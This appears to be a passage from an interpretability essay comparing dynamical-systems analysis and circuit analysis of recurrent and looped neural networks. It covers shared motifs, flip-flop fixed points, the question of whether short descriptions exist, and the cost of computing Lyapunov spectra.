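Driscoll and colleagues call such reusable pieces of dynamics "motifs". They found shared motifs in small networks and also in networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, so the sharing does not seem to result only from a lack of room for separate motifs. Turner and Barak, in *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs*, also find that networks tend to share attractors and reuse dynamics. According to *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024), extra tasks can simplify a network, because each one discourages a representation that suits only the others.

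If a network reuses motifs across tasks, its description could stay short as the number of tasks grows. With ten motifs and three stages per task, there are 10³ = 1,000 possible sequences. A description of 1,000 tasks might then need only the ten motifs and the sequence of three that each task uses.

Tasks do not have to share their dynamics. *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection* (Marschall) models a network whose connectivity is a sum of separate low-rank parts, one per task. If each part used two variables, 1,000 tasks would need 2,000 variables. The model assumes this separation, so it doesn't show that training would produce it.

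Sharing can also be imperfect. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) examined a network pretrained to track position that also had to remember landmarks. The network had about four plane attractors, rather than one map of positions and a separate memory, because its landmark memory altered the map. If every new memory altered every existing map this way, the number of maps would multiply.

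Circuit analysis also uses collective variables, since a feature is a direction involving many units. A model can reuse a feature across tasks, and Lindsey and colleagues found that features for adding numbers also operate in very different contexts that require addition. Both methods therefore go beyond single units and can identify shared parts. Where dynamical analysis has an advantage, it is that a few variables can describe a long sequence of updates.

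The evidence for motifs also comes from tasks that are unusually convenient to analyse. Versteeg and colleagues point out that the inputs in the 15-task set stay constant within each stage, so researchers can analyse each stage's fixed points separately. A looped language model also meets this condition, but only for one prompt at a time. Driscoll and colleagues followed fixed points from one task to another by changing the input in steps of 5%. Researchers could do the same between two prompts, although the intermediate inputs would not correspond to any text.

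### A memory with twenty switches

The flip-flop task shows how a short description can cover a very large number of fixed points. A network that stores K bits has 2ᴷ memories, which is 8 for three bits and 1,048,576 for twenty. If each bit follows the rule dx/dt = x − x³, with stable points at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0, the combined system has 3ᴷ fixed points, or 27 for three bits and about 3.5 billion for twenty. The list for twenty bits would be too long to read, but "20 independent switches, each set by its own input" describes all of them.

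This works only if the switches are independent. Three independent switches of this form would have 12 saddles with one unstable direction, and no fixed point could have more than three. In Sussillo and Barak's three-bit network, 16 saddles had one unstable direction and two fixed points had four. An incomplete search can miss fixed points but can't add them, so the network's dynamics are not exactly those of three such switches, though that description fits its behaviour well.

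Independence is hard to check exhaustively for twenty bits. There are about a million possible memories, each with 40 possible pulses, two per input, so testing every pulse from every memory would take about 42 million trials. Random testing takes far fewer, and 300 trials without an error would give about 95% confidence that errors occur in fewer than 1% of cases. But if one input failed only when ten other bits had a particular pattern, the failure would affect one case in 20,480, and 300 random trials would have only about a 1.5% chance of finding it.

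Checking the Jacobian is a local test that takes less work. If 20 variables are independent, none of them affects another's rate of change, so all 380 entries that link different variables should be zero. One can check these entries at any state without waiting for a pulse to produce an error. The test could still miss a rare interaction that is absent at every state tested.

### Whether a short description exists

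Both approaches could fail because the network has no short description. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) raise this possibility in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* by comparing tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid losing by following three rules. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. They suggest that any short list would leave out a lot of useful information, so nobody could play Go well by following one.

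They expect the same of networks that deal with a complicated world. When they wrote, researchers could not readily compress image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and could not interpret the compressed versions. They recommend studying the architecture, learning rule and training objective instead, since these fit into a few pages of code.

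Lillicrap and Kording argue that brains can't be summarised the way physicists summarise a gas, by its temperature and pressure. Gas atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas every brain cell may be unique and shaped by a lifetime of experience. The success of mean-field theory is consistent with their argument, because the units of a random network are statistically alike before training, and training can make them different.

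A possible reply is that training can find a shorter solution than memorisation. Some networks first memorise their training examples and later switch abruptly to a general solution, which researchers call "grokking". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this switch usually comes with a fall in the network's internal complexity. Grokking is weak evidence about language models as a whole, because the standard examples are arithmetic tasks with a short rule to find.

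*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) suggests that only certain sets of weights perform well and that these may share properties we could describe more briefly, though it accepts that the training data are not compact. This points to a better reply, which is to separate a mechanism from the information it uses. An explanation of how a recurrent layer stores values under keys and retrieves them doesn't have to list every value the layer has learned, so it can be short even if the model has learned a million facts.

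Some purposes, however, require the omitted information. Someone who wants to know which requests will make a model behave dangerously will learn little from a general account of storage and retrieval. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is therefore stronger against a complete description than against an explanation of one mechanism. It also does not favor dynamical analysis over circuit analysis, since a network's fixed points would have to encode the same information about Go as its circuits do. Lillicrap and Kording present their view as a conjecture and allow that someone may eventually find a readable intermediate language.

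### Two million state variables

Memory limits which dynamical calculations are practical at scale. A looped model with 1,000 tokens and 2,048 numbers per token has a hidden state of 2,048,000 variables. Computing its full Lyapunov spectrum with the QR algorithm requires one perturbation vector per variable, each with 2,048,000 entries. Together, these vectors contain about 4.2 trillion numbers, or 17 terabytes at four bytes each. Tracking only the 20 fastest-growing perturbations takes about 41 million numbers, or 164 megabytes.

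The difference in computing time is even larger. Making k vectors of length N perpendicular to one another takes roughly 2Nk² operations, which is 1.6 billion for 20 vectors and 1.7 × 10¹⁹ for the full set. Each loop also requires advancing every vector through the model.

Tracking twenty perturbations is often enough to assess stability. If the fastest-growing one shrinks on average, so do all the others. If the sum of the first 20 exponents is positive, the attractor has more than 20 dimensions, and measuring its dimension requires more perturbations. At a fixed point, one can also get the eigenvalues from the Jacobian's blocks for individual tokens. The 1,000 blocks have 4.2 billion entries, a thousandth of the full matrix, but they would miss temporary growth as a perturbation passes from one token to the next.

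These calculations make the parts easier to find, but each perturbation is still a list of two million unlabeled numbers. The calculations also describe only one prompt. A researcher could establish that the model settles and identify its slowest directions without learning what any of those directions represents.

### Combining the two approaches

The two approaches have different weaknesses.

| Cost | Circuit analysis | Dynamical analysis |
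|---|---|---|
| Finding the parts | Training a large dictionary, which then serves many prompts | Finding fixed points or a few perturbations, often separately for each prompt |
| Length of the description | Up to millions of edges for one prompt before pruning | A few variables if tasks share motifs, but possibly more with every task |
| Checking | Changing features, with errors that compound across layers | Disturbing the state, with a number of cases that can grow exponentially with the number of variables |

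Driscoll and colleagues have combined dynamical and circuit analysis in small networks. When they restricted the units' activity to positive values, separate clusters of units implemented the dynamical motifs, and disabling a cluster impaired the tasks that depended on it. This work links a collective variable to particular units and tests the link by disabling them.

A dictionary of features could help researchers interpret the slowest perturbations in a looped model. If a slow direction during addition consisted mainly of features for carrying a digit, they could remove those features and test whether the model still carried correctly. They could also use the dynamics to prune an attribution graph, favouring features whose effects last for many loops. AI systems might do some of this work, as they did in deriving the theory of the full Lyapunov spectrum, but someone would still have to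 check the results.

The loop's stability would affect how well this works. Suppose the dictionary adds an error of size e on every loop. If the loop halves every disturbance, the accumulated error never exceeds 2e. If disturbances keep their size, the error can reach 20e after 20 loops, and if they grow, it can become much larger. A dictionary is therefore easier to use in a model that settles quickly than in one whose state keeps drifting. Attention patterns can also change from loop to loop, so an attribution graph that holds them fixed would describe only one pass through the block.
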